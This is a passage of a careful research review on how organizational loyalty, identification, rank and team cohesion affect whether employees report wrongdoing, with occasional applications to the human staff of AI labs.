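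Only an upside-down U fit the relationship between commitment and willingness to report. Moderately committed accountants were the most willing, and those with very low or very high commitment were less so. The reformer idea therefore described accountants with low to moderate commitment, and the organization man described those with moderate to high commitment. According to Odri and colleagues, the effect appeared for internal reporting but not for external reporting.

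Suppose that commitment, *c*, runs from 1 to 7 and that willingness to report follows the formula 2 + 1.2*c* − 0.15*c*². Willingness is 3.05 for the least committed employees, rises to 4.4 at the midpoint of 4, and falls back to 3.05 for the most committed. A researcher will find that willingness rises with commitment at a company where most people score between 1 and 4, and that it falls with commitment where most score between 4 and 7. If employees are spread evenly over the whole range and she fits a straight line, she will find no relationship, even though commitment matters a good deal.

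This pattern could explain some of the conflict between other surveys. It also matters for organizations that attract believers. If most people at an AI lab joined because of its mission, many of them may be past the point where more commitment starts to make people quieter. Applying even accurate surveys of ordinary workplaces to the lab would then lead to the wrong conclusion.

The upside-down U fits over-identification, in which the most devoted members suppress their own doubts. But the evidence for the curve comes mainly from one survey of accountants done more than thirty years ago. Tests for curves can also indicate a decline when the line rises and then only levels off. We would want to see the decline in another sample, preferably one with many highly committed people, before relying on it.

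### Whether people would do what they say

All of these surveys measure intentions, and saying one would report a superior is much easier than doing it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whistleblowing intentions than to actual whistleblowing. The correlation between commitment and actual whistleblowing is therefore probably smaller than the .31 correlation between commitment and intention.

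Oelrich (2021) points out in *Intention without action* that studies often raise the concern that hypothetical choices don't predict behavior, but that scholars had done little to investigate it since Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran. Surveys of people who have witnessed wrongdoing avoid this problem, though they have others.

The way people answer questionnaires could also create a false link between loyalty and reporting. The Serbian participants rated their commitment and their willingness to report in the same ten minutes. Someone who wants to look like a good employee will rate both highly, since a good employee is loyal and reports problems to her manager. The wish to look good would have less effect on answers about going to the press, which many people consider disloyal. This could explain why commitment clearly correlated with internal reporting but not with external reporting in the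 Serbian data, even if it had no effect on either. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting data in two waves, but an employee who exaggerates her virtues in one wave will probably do so in the next.

More important for the theories, people answering these questionnaires are usually told that the wrongdoing exists. Participants in the Serbian survey said what they would do if they found wrongdoing at work, but the survey didn't describe any. Such questions skip noticing and judging wrongdoing, the steps where motivated perception is supposed to operate. An employee could honestly say that she would report any wrongdoing she found, but never find any. A positive correlation between loyalty and reporting in such a survey is good evidence about people who have already recognized a problem, but very weak evidence that loyal employees would report more problems overall.

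### Breaking rules to help the employer

Research on unethical pro-organizational behavior covers some of what those surveys miss, because an employee who would hide damaging information for her company has either excused the act or decided that the company matters more.

In their two field studies, Umphress and colleagues found that the effect of identification depended on employees' belief in repaying good treatment. Gratitude could explain this, but they also mention that employees with this belief may expect the company to reward them later.

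Bingham, one of the three researchers, described Enron to BYU News, his university's news service, as a "high-mission, strong-values organization". The energy company collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its case is a reason not to assume that a company with strong stated values will behave well, but a single company chosen because of how it ended can't show whether firms with a mission misbehave more often than others.

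Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023) later pooled 31 survey samples, covering 8,861 people, in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*. The average correlation between identification and unethical pro-organizational behavior was .188, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .125 to .251. This correlation is small but fairly certain. If employees were split in half by identification, about 56 percent of the more identified half would be above the median in willingness to behave this way, compared with 44 percent of the less identified half. The estimate is corrected upward because questionnaires measure both things imperfectly, so the correlations in the original surveys were somewhat weaker on average.

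The link was stronger among men, though the confidence interval for that difference begins at zero. Age and years with the organization made no significant difference. If identification deepens over the years, we might expect a stronger link among long-serving employees, but a meta-analysis could easily miss this because it compares whole samples, which usually mix new and long-serving staff.

A larger meta-analysis of 54 studies and 14,836 people found that the strength of the link also depends on national culture, including how individualistic a country is and how far its people accept unequal power. Applying an average to any particular workplace is therefore risky. The research on reporting has the same problem, because its surveys cover employees of Chinese organizations, Serbians, Turkish factory workers and accountants, but no group much like the staff of a California technology company.

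In *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, Steele, Rees and Berry (2024) questioned whether loyalty is the main reason employees act unethically to benefit their employer. They noted that researchers had mostly attributed this behavior to employees' attachment to an employer who treats them well. If that is right, selfish people should do it less. Steele and colleagues collected existing results on traits and attitudes that reflect either concern for others or self-interest, and compared how strongly each group was associated with the behavior.

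| | Concern for others | Self-interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average size of correlation, ignoring plus or minus signs | .09 | .33 |
| Predictions that the data supported | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

In the terms used earlier, a correlation of .09 means 53 percent against 47, and one of .33 means about 61 against 39. Self-interest predicts the behavior much better. The .188 for identification is consistent with this, because .09 is an average over several different measures, some of which can be higher. Steele and colleagues propose a new definition of the behavior that allows for both loyalty and self-interest as motives.

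Self-interest makes the results on identification harder to interpret. An employee who hides a product defect protects her company, but she also protects her bonus and perhaps her chance of promotion. People with a good future at a company have reason to identify with it and also have more to gain from its success. If a survey measures only identification, some of the effect of self-interest will look like an effect of loyalty. This problem would be particularly bad at a company that pays its staff in shares.

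Unethical pro-organizational behavior also differs from silence. It includes acts that have little to do with dissent, such as exaggerating a product's quality to a customer. An employee can refuse to take part in any deception and still say nothing when colleagues do, or she can tell her manager about a problem while helping to hide it from everyone else. A positive correlation between identification and this behavior therefore doesn't establish how identification correlates with keeping quiet, although the concealment included in this behavior is close to keeping quiet.

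Research on public employees suggests that a mission can also contribute to this behavior. *The Disconnect Between Ethical Motivation and Behavior*, a Korean study, examined employees' public service motivation, identification with their organization and unethical pro-organizational behavior. Employees who wanted to serve the public tended to identify more with their organization, and those who identified more were more willing to break ethical rules for it. Once the analysis accounted for identification, public service motivation had no separate link with the behavior.

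One interpretation is that a mission becomes risky when people shift their loyalty from the cause to the organization that claims to serve it. Someone who joined an agency to help the public may come to feel that protecting the agency is helping the public. But the statistics would look much the same if people who already identified with their agency came to describe themselves as more public-spirited.

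The state agency employees who were more motivated to serve the public were also more willing to report misconduct internally. The two results are compatible because they concern different audiences. A public-spirited employee could tell her director that a program is failing and then help the director keep the failure out of the newspapers, believing both times that she was helping the people the program serves.

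## Records of what employees actually reported

US officials have surveyed federal employees for decades, typically asking whether they personally observed illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the past 12 months and, if so, whom they told. The answers are anonymous self-reports, and people may misremember or flatter themselves. But the answers describe actual events that carried real risks, and the samples are large enough to compare managers with the people below them.

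### Executives reported less

The first study in *Hierarchical Rank and Principled Dissent* (2017), by Jessica Kennedy and Cameron Anderson, uses a 1992 survey of 11,162 federal employees at five levels of rank. About 16 percent of them had reported illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year, and executives had 64 percent lower odds of reporting than employees at the lowest level. Kennedy started studying rank because her own experience didn't match earlier research, which implied that people at the top had the confidence and influence to stop unethical practices, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study finds that as leaders gain power, dissent against unethical behavior*.

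To turn that into percentages, we have to assume a rate for the lowest level. If it was also 16 percent, the odds of reporting at that level were 16 to 84, or 0.19. The executives' odds would be 0.36 times as high, or 0.069, which means that about 6.4 percent of them would have reported something. This is only an illustration, because the real 16 percent is an average over all five levels.

The main measure is also very broad. It counts anyone who told somebody about the activity, including family and friends, so a clerk who complained to her husband counts as having dissented. When Kennedy and Anderson left those conversations out, the reduction in odds fell from 64 percent to 47 percent. If 12 percent of the lowest-level employees reported by this stricter standard (another assumed figure), about 7 percent of executives would have. The gap is still large, but some of the original difference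 came from lower-ranking staff talking more to family and friends, which has little to do with challenging an employer.

Executives might report less for reasons other than greater loyalty. An executive who learns that a contractor is overcharging may be able to cancel the contract herself, which leaves her nothing to report. She may also never see the padded timesheets that a clerk sees, because she works from budgets and summaries that other people prepare, and they may leave out embarrassing details. Or she may have approved the wasteful program, so reporting it would implicate her.

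Kennedy and Anderson favor the explanation from Kennedy's earlier theory, that rank strengthens identification. The 1992 survey didn't measure identification, so they tested this explanation in two later experiments.

### Managers who noticed something

Other research appears to contradict the 1992 result. Near and Miceli's *The Relationships among Beliefs, Organizational Position, and Whistle-Blowing Status* (1984) divided federal employees into those who had seen no wrongdoing, those who had seen it and kept quiet, those who had reported it internally, and those who had reported it externally. Those who reported wrongdoing tended to hold higher positions than those who kept quiet. The 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also describes whistleblowers as more likely than silent witnesses to be supervisors or hold senior posts.

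*Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) gives newer figures from the 2010 Merit Principles Survey. The US Merit Systems Protection Board sent the survey to 71,970 full-time federal employees and received 42,020 usable responses. About 9 percent of respondents had observed illegal or wasteful activity. Bergemann and Aven excluded some of these witnesses, including those for whom they couldn't tell whether anyone with authority had heard about the activity. Of the remaining 2,901, 54 percent had reported what they saw. Telling family or friends did not count as reporting.

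Supervisors who witnessed wrongdoing had about 1.7 times the odds of reporting it, compared with similar witnesses who weren't supervisors. Since about a third of the sample were supervisors, this works out to roughly 63 percent of supervisors and 50 percent of other witnesses reporting what they saw. Some of this difference may not reflect courage, because reporting wrongdoing can be part of a supervisor's job. For example, a supervisor who tells her boss that a subordinate has been stealing counts as a whistleblower.

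These findings don't contradict the 1992 result, because Kennedy and Anderson compared all employees at each rank, while the other studies compared only people who had noticed something. Kennedy had already found both patterns in *Power and Dissent*, apparently in the same 1992 survey.

If half of low-ranking witnesses report wrongdoing, then 32 percent of all low-ranking employees must have noticed some for 16 percent to have reported it. If 63 percent of executive witnesses report it, then only about 10 percent of all executives must have noticed some for 6.4 percent to have reported it.

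| | Lowest level | Executives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed wrongdoing | 32% | 10% |
| Reported it, if they noticed | 50% | 63% |
| Reported, out of everyone | 16% | 6.4% |

This calculation mixes two surveys eighteen years apart and assumes executives behave like supervisors, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Only 0.4 percent of respondents in 2010 were on the executive pay system, too few to analyze separately. Still, if senior people are at least as willing as others to report what they notice, their lower overall reporting rate must come from noticing less or judging fewer things to be wrong.

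That makes some of the innocent explanations less convincing. If executives usually fixed problems instead of reporting them, or stayed quiet because they were implicated, senior people who noticed wrongdoing should report it less often than junior ones. Supervisors, at least, seem to report it more often. But an executive who fixed something quickly might not remember it as illegal or wasteful, so these explanations could still account for part of the gap.

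The remaining explanations are that senior people are exposed to less wrongdoing and that they are slower to see it as wrong. Only the second would support the theory that loyalty silences people, and the surveys can't separate the two. Separating them would require showing people of different ranks the same practice and asking what they think of it.

### Who gets promoted

If senior people judge their organization more kindly, that may be because managers prefer to promote people who don't complain, rather than because promotion changed their views.

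In two studies published in 2025, Troy Smith, Bradley Kirkman and colleagues looked at how leaders respond to employees who challenge them. They compared "challenging voice", such as raising concerns about a decision or a strategy, with "supportive voice", such as praising the workplace. According to NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line*, the first study followed 143 managers on professional MBA programs in China and 266 of their employees through three surveys over six weeks. Leaders gave less power to employees who challenged them and more to those who supported them. They saw challengers as threats to their leadership, and took support as a sign that an employee shared their goals.

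The second study was an experiment, so it offers better evidence about cause. The researchers asked 528 American adults to imagine being a corporate leader and randomly assigned each of them one of six descriptions of an employee. The results matched those of the first study. But in both studies, leaders did not feel threatened by a challenger who also helped them a lot, for example by taking on work when the leader was overloaded. These employees had earned some freedom to disagree, which is similar to Hollander's idiosyncrasy credits.

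A small preference of this kind could have a large effect after several promotions. Suppose that half of new employees would report wrongdoing, and that at every promotion they are 80 percent as likely to advance as those who wouldn't. After the four promotions needed to reach the highest of five levels, the ratio of reporters to non-reporters falls from 1 to 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Only 29 percent of people at the top would report, compared with half of new employees, although nobody became more loyal or changed their mind.

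However, federal supervisors who witness wrongdoing report it more often than other witnesses do, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that agencies promote people who stay silent about it. The data fit better with the idea that organizations promote people who see few problems in the first place, perhaps because they really share their managers' goals. Those people could rise without hiding any objections, and would still report something they thought was plainly wrong.

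Giving an employee more power is also not the same as promoting her. In addition, the challenges in these studies concerned ordinary workplace decisions rather than ethics. A manager might resent someone who questions his strategy but appreciate someone who catches a thief, though this is less likely if he is involved in the theft. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) cite several studies in which people who had gone along with questionable behavior disparaged those who spoke out against it.

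To separate the effects of selection and promotion, researchers would need to follow the same employees for years, recording what they object to before and after they are promoted.

### Fairness, loyalty and the people nearby

Loyalty may also matter among employees of the same rank. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young describe whistleblowing as a conflict between fairness, which means holding everyone to the same rules, and loyalty, which means protecting one's own group. They found in five studies that people's willingness to report depended on which of the two they put first.

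In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (2019), the same researchers, Dungan, Young and Waytz, used the 2010 federal data to compare employees' moral concerns with other possible influences on reporting. Alice Walton writes in Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* that moral concerns mattered more than employees' feelings about their employers, their fear of reprisal or their satisfaction with recognition and rewards. She adds that concern for others was the strongest predictor.

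This suggests that loyalty to the employer is not the main factor in whether a federal employee reports wrongdoing, and that an employer whose mission attracts people who care about others might end up with staff who are more willing to report it. But the strongest predictor in a survey can still be weak. Respondents also described their character after the events, so someone who had reported a colleague might see herself as caring about others partly because she had made the report.

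Employees are often more loyal to the people they work with every day than to the organization. Bergemann and Aven mention a 2003 study in which 30 percent of midshipmen at the US Naval Academy did not report honor code violations they witnessed, out of loyalty to their peers. In their own analysis, they studied cases where the wrongdoer was outside the witness's team. They measured team cohesion by how strongly employees agreed, on a five-point scale, that "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork exists in my work unit", and then estimated how likely a witness was to report.

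| Location of the wrongdoer | Least cohesive teams | Most cohesive teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the witness's team | 61% | 48% |
| Outside it | 42% | 59% |

Members of close teams protected each other but were more willing to report people outside the team. Bergemann and Aven think they were more willing to report outsiders because teammates would back them up and help shield them from retaliation. If so, loyalty to colleagues can make it safer to report outsiders, even though it discourages reporting teammates. These two effects partly cancel when all wrongdoing is counted together, so researchers whose survey didn't record where the wrongdoer worked could conclude that team loyalty hardly matters.

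Employees rated their team after deciding whether to report. Reporting a teammate could easily ruin cooperation in the team, which would produce the first row of the table even if cohesion had no effect on reporting. Bergemann and Aven therefore repeated the analysis without people who described any reaction from coworkers or managers, such as anger, reprisals or credit for reporting, and again without people whose identity had become known. The pattern remained about as strong both times. This makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a team can also deteriorate when a member feels guilty or others suspect her of reporting.

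Another check used answers from 33,755 respondents who had also said how likely they would be to report different kinds of people. Those in more cohesive teams were slightly less willing to report a teammate and slightly more willing to report another federal employee. Between the least and most cohesive teams, willingness to report a teammate fell by only about 0.07 standard deviations and willingness to report another federal employee rose by only about 0.08, relative to how each person answered the other questions.

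That is surprising because in the meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, intentions were usually more strongly linked to other factors than actions were. The two results from 2010 use different scales, so we can't say how much bigger the effect on behavior was. But a researcher who had collected only the intentions could reasonably have decided that cohesion was not worth pursuing. Hypothetical questions may exaggerate the effects of some ties and miss those of others.

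Finally, Bergemann and Aven ran an experiment with 294 employed Americans. Participants imagined seeing a man named Jaime put expensive product samples in his bag to take home, against company policy. The researchers randomly varied whether Jaime belonged to the participant's team and whether the team got along. When the team got along, participants were less willing to report Jaime if he was a teammate and more willing if he wasn't. Random assignment rules out the problem with timing, but participants knew the decision was imaginary.

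Team cohesion differs from identification with an employer, so this evidence doesn't directly show how loyal employees treat the organization itself. It does suggest that researchers should ask whom an employee is loyal to. At an AI lab, for example, a close-knit safety team might be quick to report a product group that skipped a test, but slow to report one of its own members for signing off on a test nobody ran.

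Witnesses were also more likely to report more serious wrongdoing. Those who said the activity happened frequently had about 2.4 times the odds of reporting it as those who said it happened once or rarely, a larger difference than between supervisors and other witnesses. Length of service made little difference. Longer-serving employees were, if anything, slightly less likely to report, whereas Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that they were more likely to.

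### What kind of wrongdoing, and whom they told

Most of the activities that federal employees could choose from in 2010, such as stealing government property, taking bribes and wasting money, hurt the government itself. Packer's model predicts that loyal employees will object to such harm. Wrongdoing that helps the organization at other people's expense would be a harder test, but Bergemann and Aven say they couldn't identify such cases. One category covered tolerating dangers to public health or safety, which is closer to what an AI researcher might worry about, but they didn't report its results separately.

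The surveys also miss much of the moral objection that Wellman and colleagues distinguish from whistleblowing. They don't record an employee's objection to a procedure that nobody regards as illegal or wasteful, or a problem that a team handles on its own. Bergemann and Aven suggest that close teams may handle problems this way more often, so some of the people those teams seem to be shielding may have been told by teammates to stop.

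These results include public dissent but don't show it separately. Employees in 2010 could say they had told the news media, law enforcement, congressional staff or an outside advocacy group. Bergemann and Aven combined all of these with telling an immediate supervisor. Since the vast majority of whistleblowers report internally, the results mainly describe what makes employees go to a boss or an agency official.

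There is little evidence either way on whether commitment to an employer keeps people from reporting wrongdoing externally. *Predictors of external whistleblowing* (1998), by Sims and Keenan, found that supervisor support and informal policies significantly predicted external whistleblowing, but commitment, job satisfaction and length of service did not. Similarly, commitment had almost no correlation with willingness to report externally in the Serbian survey. But Sims and Keenan also used hypothetical scenarios, so their study doesn't show what committed employees do in real cases.

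Applying the federal results to a private company is risky for other reasons. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which runs the survey, also has the job of protecting federal employees from reprisals for whistleblowing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB)* explains. Employees with that protection may feel freer to report wrongdoing than company employees who have no such board to appeal to. The typical respondent in 2010 had also worked for the government for about 15 years, longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. Federal agencies also don't pay staff in shares, so these employees could report wrongdoing without worrying that the news would lower the value of their own savings.

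## Experiments on rank, loyalty and dissent

Promotion may make people less willing to object, or agencies may promote people who rarely object. We can't distinguish these explanations using the federal surveys, but we can with experiments in which researchers pick the leaders at random. If those leaders object less than other participants, their rank is the likely cause.

### An election decided by chance

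Kennedy and Anderson ran such an experiment with 271 participants, who were about 21 on average and connected to a university on the US West Coast. Kennedy described it in her dissertation, *Power and Dissent*, before it became the second study in their 2017 article.

Participants arrived in groups of six and introduced themselves. Each then sat at a screened-off computer, answered questions about their personality and moral views, and wrote three sentences of advice for a business school case. They next read scripted answers that they thought came from the other members, and divided ten "leadership points" among those five people. The leader would make key decisions, evaluate the others and decide whether they got a bonus. The votes made no difference. The computer told some participants at random that they had received 32 points and would lead the group. It told others that they had received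 6 points and would not, and told the rest nothing about the result.

Next, the group had to advise a second group, which had supposedly promised to follow the advice. Lying would earn the participant's group six dollars at the second group's expense. Before the participant spoke, four messages appeared in a chat room, apparently from other members. All four favored lying for some participants and telling the truth for others.

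In Quillette's *Why Powerful People Fail to Stop Bad Behaviour by Their Underlings*, Kennedy and Anderson report that only 14 percent of leaders spoke against a majority that wanted to lie, compared with almost 40 percent of other participants. That makes the leaders' odds of dissenting about a quarter of the others', which matches the article's overall result of 75 percent lower odds.

Leaders also dissented less when the majority favored honesty and dissent meant arguing for a lie, so they were not simply more inclined to lie. High rank seems to have made people go along with the group, whatever it wanted. If so, promotion should make people behave better in an honest organization and worse in a dishonest one.

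But the study offers little evidence about the effect of rank in honest groups. Only 20 percent of all participants dissented, or about 54 people, and most of them were objecting to a lie. If the six experimental groups were equal in size, perhaps a dozen people, split across three ranks, argued against an honest majority. Kennedy found no sign that the effect of rank depended on what the majority wanted, but with so few dissenters she could easily have missed a difference.

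The estimate of the overall effect is also imprecise. In the dissertation's analysis, which adjusts for gender and ethnicity, leaders had 65 percent lower odds of dissent than participants who heard nothing about the election. The reported test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 86 percent lower odds. Rank probably reduced dissent in this experiment, but the reduction could have been slight or very large.

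Losing the election made no measurable difference to dissent. People who received 6 points had about the same odds of dissenting as people who heard nothing (odds ratio 1.05). One reason may be that losing affected how powerful and respected participants felt less than winning did. On a seven-point scale of those feelings, winning raised the average by 0.78 and losing lowered it by 0.46. A poor score from five strangers is also very different from ten years in a junior job, so this result is weak evidence about people at the bottom of real organizations.

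### How much identification explains

Kennedy and Anderson think leaders objected less because winning made them identify with the group. They tested this explanation with a mediation analysis, using four questions about identification that participants answered between hearing the election result and playing the game. The analysis estimates how much winning raised identification, then how much identification lowered dissent among people with the same election result, and multiplies the two estimates.

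To estimate how much chance could have affected the product, Kennedy drew 1,000 new samples from her participants, so that some people appeared twice in a sample and others not at all, and repeated the calculation for each sample. Researchers usually accept the explanation if the resulting 95 percent interval excludes zero.

In the dissertation, the interval ran from −.68 to −.04, so it barely excluded zero. In the 2017 article, the interval includes zero without the control for gender. Controlling for gender is legitimate and can make an estimate more precise, but a result that depends on one control is fragile, especially since gender had no significant effect on dissent in the dissertation's analysis.

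Even if identification does make leaders dissent less, it explains only part of the difference. Two raters who didn't know the hypotheses scored how strongly each chat message disagreed with the group, from 1 to 6. Leaders averaged 0.51 points lower than people who heard nothing about the election, and identification accounted for 0.14 of those points, or just over a quarter. Kennedy also checked whether leaders agreed more because they were in a better mood or felt that the group had rewarded them fairly, but neither explained the result.

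Leaders may have felt indebted to the people who had just elected them, a possibility Kennedy mentions. This would matter for applying the result to companies, where executives usually decide promotions. A new director who feels indebted might defer to the executives who chose her but argue freely with her own team. Some leaders may also have thought their job was to express what the group wanted.

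Fear of being disliked is a less convincing explanation. Wellman and colleagues ran three experiments on how observers react to moral objections, starting with participants' own experiences at work. Observers expect people with legitimate power to object to questionable practices and people without it to comply. Objectors tend to seem less warm than people who go along, but the difference is smaller for powerful people because observers expect them to object. Leaders in the lying game could therefore have objected with less risk of being disliked than anyone else, though they may not have known it.

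A more basic weakness of a mediation analysis is that nobody randomly assigned identification itself. A naturally agreeable person might feel close to the group and also vote with it, without either causing the other. In their third study, Kennedy and Anderson tried to solve this problem by changing how easily participants could identify with their group.

The study's 152 usable participants faced a decision about how to price blood. If rank silences people by making them identify with the group, it should do so only when they can identify with it, and Kennedy and Anderson found this pattern. When they made identification easy, leaders' odds of dissenting were 0.32 times those of the comparison group. For example, if 40 percent of the comparison group dissented, about 18 percent of leaders would. Rank had no significant effect when they did not make identification easy.

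But a significant effect in one condition and none in the other doesn't show that the two conditions differ, because the second effect could be real but too small to detect. The proper test is the interaction, which compares the two effects directly. Its p-value was .048, so if the effect of rank were the same in both conditions, a difference at least this large would appear in about 1 of every 21 such experiments. With 152 people spread over at least four combinations of rank and identification, a few different votes could have raised the p-value above the usual cutoff of .05.

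It also isn't clear that the experiment changed identification as intended. Making identification easy should have increased it more among leaders than among other people, but that interaction was not significant. The conditions may have affected dissent in some other way, or the questions about identification may have been too crude to detect a real change. The study is some evidence for Kennedy and Anderson's explanation, but it isn't conclusive.

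### Experiments that found no effect on dissent

Kennedy's dissertation also contains two smaller experiments that are not in the 2017 article. In one, 93 undergraduates imagined being a legal officer at a university that wanted to buy neighboring land. Half read that they were among the most powerful people in their division, and half that they were among the least powerful. Their legal team then proposed to leak false rumors, make false promises and gather information by deception.

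The students who imagined having power identified much more with their division, scoring 6.10 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.17. Yet they objected to the plan as much as the others did. If identification strongly reduces dissent, such a big difference should have made them object less.

Kennedy suggests that the setting may have been too imaginary, or that everyone wanted to seem willing to speak up. The difference in identification may also have been partly artificial. The powerful students had just read that their colleagues liked and respected them and made them feel very well accepted, while the others had read that they felt somewhat excluded. People who are told they feel accepted will probably say they feel connected. The experiment is therefore weak evidence both that rank raises identification and that identification has no effect.

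The other experiment was more realistic. Sixty adults introduced themselves to a group, and some of them learned that the group had elected them leader. The participants played the staff of a company facing a hostile takeover. The would-be buyer had offered a truce for talks, and the group could either accept the meeting or use the time to prepare defenses and then refuse to meet. Refusing guaranteed each member $12 and left the other side with $8 each. Accepting could have given everyone $12, but at some risk. All four scripted messages favored exploiting the truce to prepare defenses.

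Leaders went along with this about as often as everyone else, but afterwards they rated the group's decision as more ethical than the others did (4.74 out of 7, compared with 3.72). They did not rate it as more competent, so they weren't just praising everything the group did. This fits the idea that rank changes what people see as wrong. Asking participants to list relevant ethical virtues before the discussion changed neither their ratings nor their votes, which suggests that a reminder about ethics may not make leaders more critical.

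Kennedy thinks worries about losing money may have affected the votes more than ethics did. With only 60 people, the experiment could also have missed a substantial effect on dissent.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of high rank on identification | Effect of high rank on dissent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined legal officer | 93 | Higher | None found |
| Lying game | 271 | Higher | Lower |
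| Takeover game | 60 | Not reported | None found, though leaders thought the decision more ethical |
| Blood pricing | 152 | No clear change in the effect when identification was easy | Lower only when identification was easy |

The 2017 article reports two experiments, both of which found that rank reduced dissent in at least some conditions. The dissertation includes two more that the article leaves out, and neither found an effect on dissent. Those two are smaller and have obvious flaws, but researchers look harder for flaws in experiments that don't find the expected effect, so we shouldn't ignore these results.

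No other team appears to have published a replication of the lying game or the blood-pricing experiment. Researchers have repeated some related studies. *Corruption and hierarchy* repeats two studies by Fath and Kay on hierarchy and perceived corruption, and *The individual and situational factors predicting unethical behaviour in the workplace* (2025) repeats a 1996 study by Jones and Kavanagh. Neither paper tests whether promotion makes people object less.

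A useful replication would need far more people than the original, which averaged about 45 in each of its six groups. If the true gap were half as big as the one in the lying game, with, say, 40 percent of ordinary members and 27 percent of leaders dissenting, researchers would need about 275 people in each of those two groups to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

### Loyalty when rivals are close

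Researchers in China and the United States tested whether people who identify with an organization use moral disengagement, the set of excuses that Bandura described, to justify what it does. In their first study, employees who identified more strongly with their organization engaged in more unethical behavior on its behalf, and moral disengagement partly explained the link. In the second, this pattern was stronger among employees who thought their industry was highly competitive.

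A survey can't establish that competition was responsible. "Our rivals would do the same" is a common excuse, so people who have already excused their company's behavior may exaggerate how fierce the competition is. The third study reduced this problem by using a vignette, a short description of a workplace situation written by the researchers, and it produced the same pattern. But participants were judging a hypothetical situation, so the misconduct could neither help their careers nor get them into trouble.

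If the result holds for AI companies, equally loyal staff should excuse more when a rival is about to release a similar model than when their lab is far ahead. We could test this by comparing what the same staff accept in calm periods with what they accept in the weeks around a competitor's launch.

Competition could also partly explain why leaders kept quiet in the lying game. In Kennedy and Anderson's main comparison, the lie always gained money for the participant's group at another group's expense. Rank might have less effect on decisions that involve no outside group, such as whether a manager is treating her own staff badly.

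### Loyal people who object

In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, Packer set out the normative conflict model, which predicts that loyal members will sometimes object more than others. Packer and Chasteen tested this in four studies in *Loyal Deviance* (2010). In the first, they asked people about past disagreements in their groups, and those who identified strongly with their group said they had spoken up for its sake. People tend to remember their motives as better than they were, so this study alone is weak evidence.

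Two of the other studies were experiments in which people thought for a few minutes about a norm of their own group. Those who identified strongly with the group were willing to dissent if they had considered how the norm could harm the group, but not if they had considered how it could harm individuals. This result is unusual for research on loyalty because the norm and the group stayed the same while the kind of harm people considered varied.

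A researcher who wants loyal colleagues to oppose a shortened safety test will probably do better by arguing that a failure could ruin the lab than by describing the users it might hurt. But this works only when the lab has something to lose.

Packer and Chasteen's results conflict less with those of the lying game than they may seem to. The lie helped the group and harmed strangers, so loyal members had no reason to object on the group's behalf. The honest groups fit less well. Telling the truth cost the group six dollars, so under the model we might expect leaders, who identified more with the group, to object more to honesty, but if anything they objected less. However, six dollars is a trivial harm, and few people of any rank in those groups argued for lying.

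Dahling and Gutworth point out that most early tests of the model used informal or opinion-based groups. People can leave such groups without losing a salary. Their third study therefore looked at working adults and measured how much psychological discomfort they felt about conflicts with their organization's norms. Identification with the organization was associated with more constructive rule-breaking only among people who felt high discomfort. A company that keeps its staff comfortable, for instance by giving a reassuring explanation for every controversial decision, could therefore have many devoted employees and very little dissent.

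Loyalty looks like more of an obstacle in 2013 research by Waytz, Dungan and Young. In some of their experiments, participants wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty before deciding whether they would report someone's misconduct. Those who wrote about fairness were more willing to report it. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so differences in the participants' personalities are unlikely to explain the result.

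This procedure sets fairness against loyalty, while Packer and Chasteen's experiments let people show loyalty by objecting. Unless we know what people would have done without writing anything, we also can't tell how much fairness increased their willingness to report and how much loyalty reduced it. Most of the reports that Waytz and colleagues asked about concerned wrongdoing by an individual. Reporting a colleague who steals can protect an employer, so people who put loyalty first may have been thinking about the colleague and not the organization.

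What a person thinks loyalty requires may therefore matter as much as how loyal she is. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied why people dissent, and have paid less attention to how dissenters see their own loyalty. It suggests that dissenters might value loyalty less and think of themselves as disloyal on principle, or might see themselves as the loyal ones. Groups judge members more kindly when they consider them loyal and expect their support in future, so an objector who says she is trying to save the company may keep more of her colleagues' goodwill than one who says she owes it nothing.

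### When the employer does good

None of these experiments gave a group a mission. The closest evidence comes from economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni, who hired more than 3,000 people for a short job and told some of them that the firm would also give to charity. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. List and Momeni tested whether a firm's good works make its staff behave better, as many companies hope.

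List and Momeni report the opposite in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021). At least a fifth more workers shirked their main task when the firm gave to charity. They think the cause was moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel entitled to behave a little worse afterwards. The workers seem to have treated the donation as partly their own good deed, and so felt less guilty about cheating the firm.

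This is good evidence that a good cause doesn't automatically make workers more honest, but much weaker evidence about dissent. The workers cheated their employer for their own benefit, whereas someone who keeps quiet about a dangerous product is usually helping her employer. They also worked only briefly for a firm they knew almost nothing about. The charity had no connection with their work, while an AI safety researcher thinks of her work itself as the good deed.

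Licensing could still affect her. If she believes she already does a lot of good by working at a careful lab, she may feel she doesn't also have to challenge one bad decision. But the same belief could equally make the decision harder to accept, because the decision would undermine her reason for working there. An experiment on shirking can't show which reaction is more common.

### From an hour to a career

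Participants in the lying game had known their group for less than an hour, so the experiment could produce only the shallow, situated identification that Ashforth and colleagues describe. If even this affects dissent, years of shared work might affect it much more. But the students had little reason to resist. The lie was worth six dollars, nobody was in danger, and they had no professional code or reputation to protect. An engineer who thinks a product could kill someone has much stronger reasons to object.

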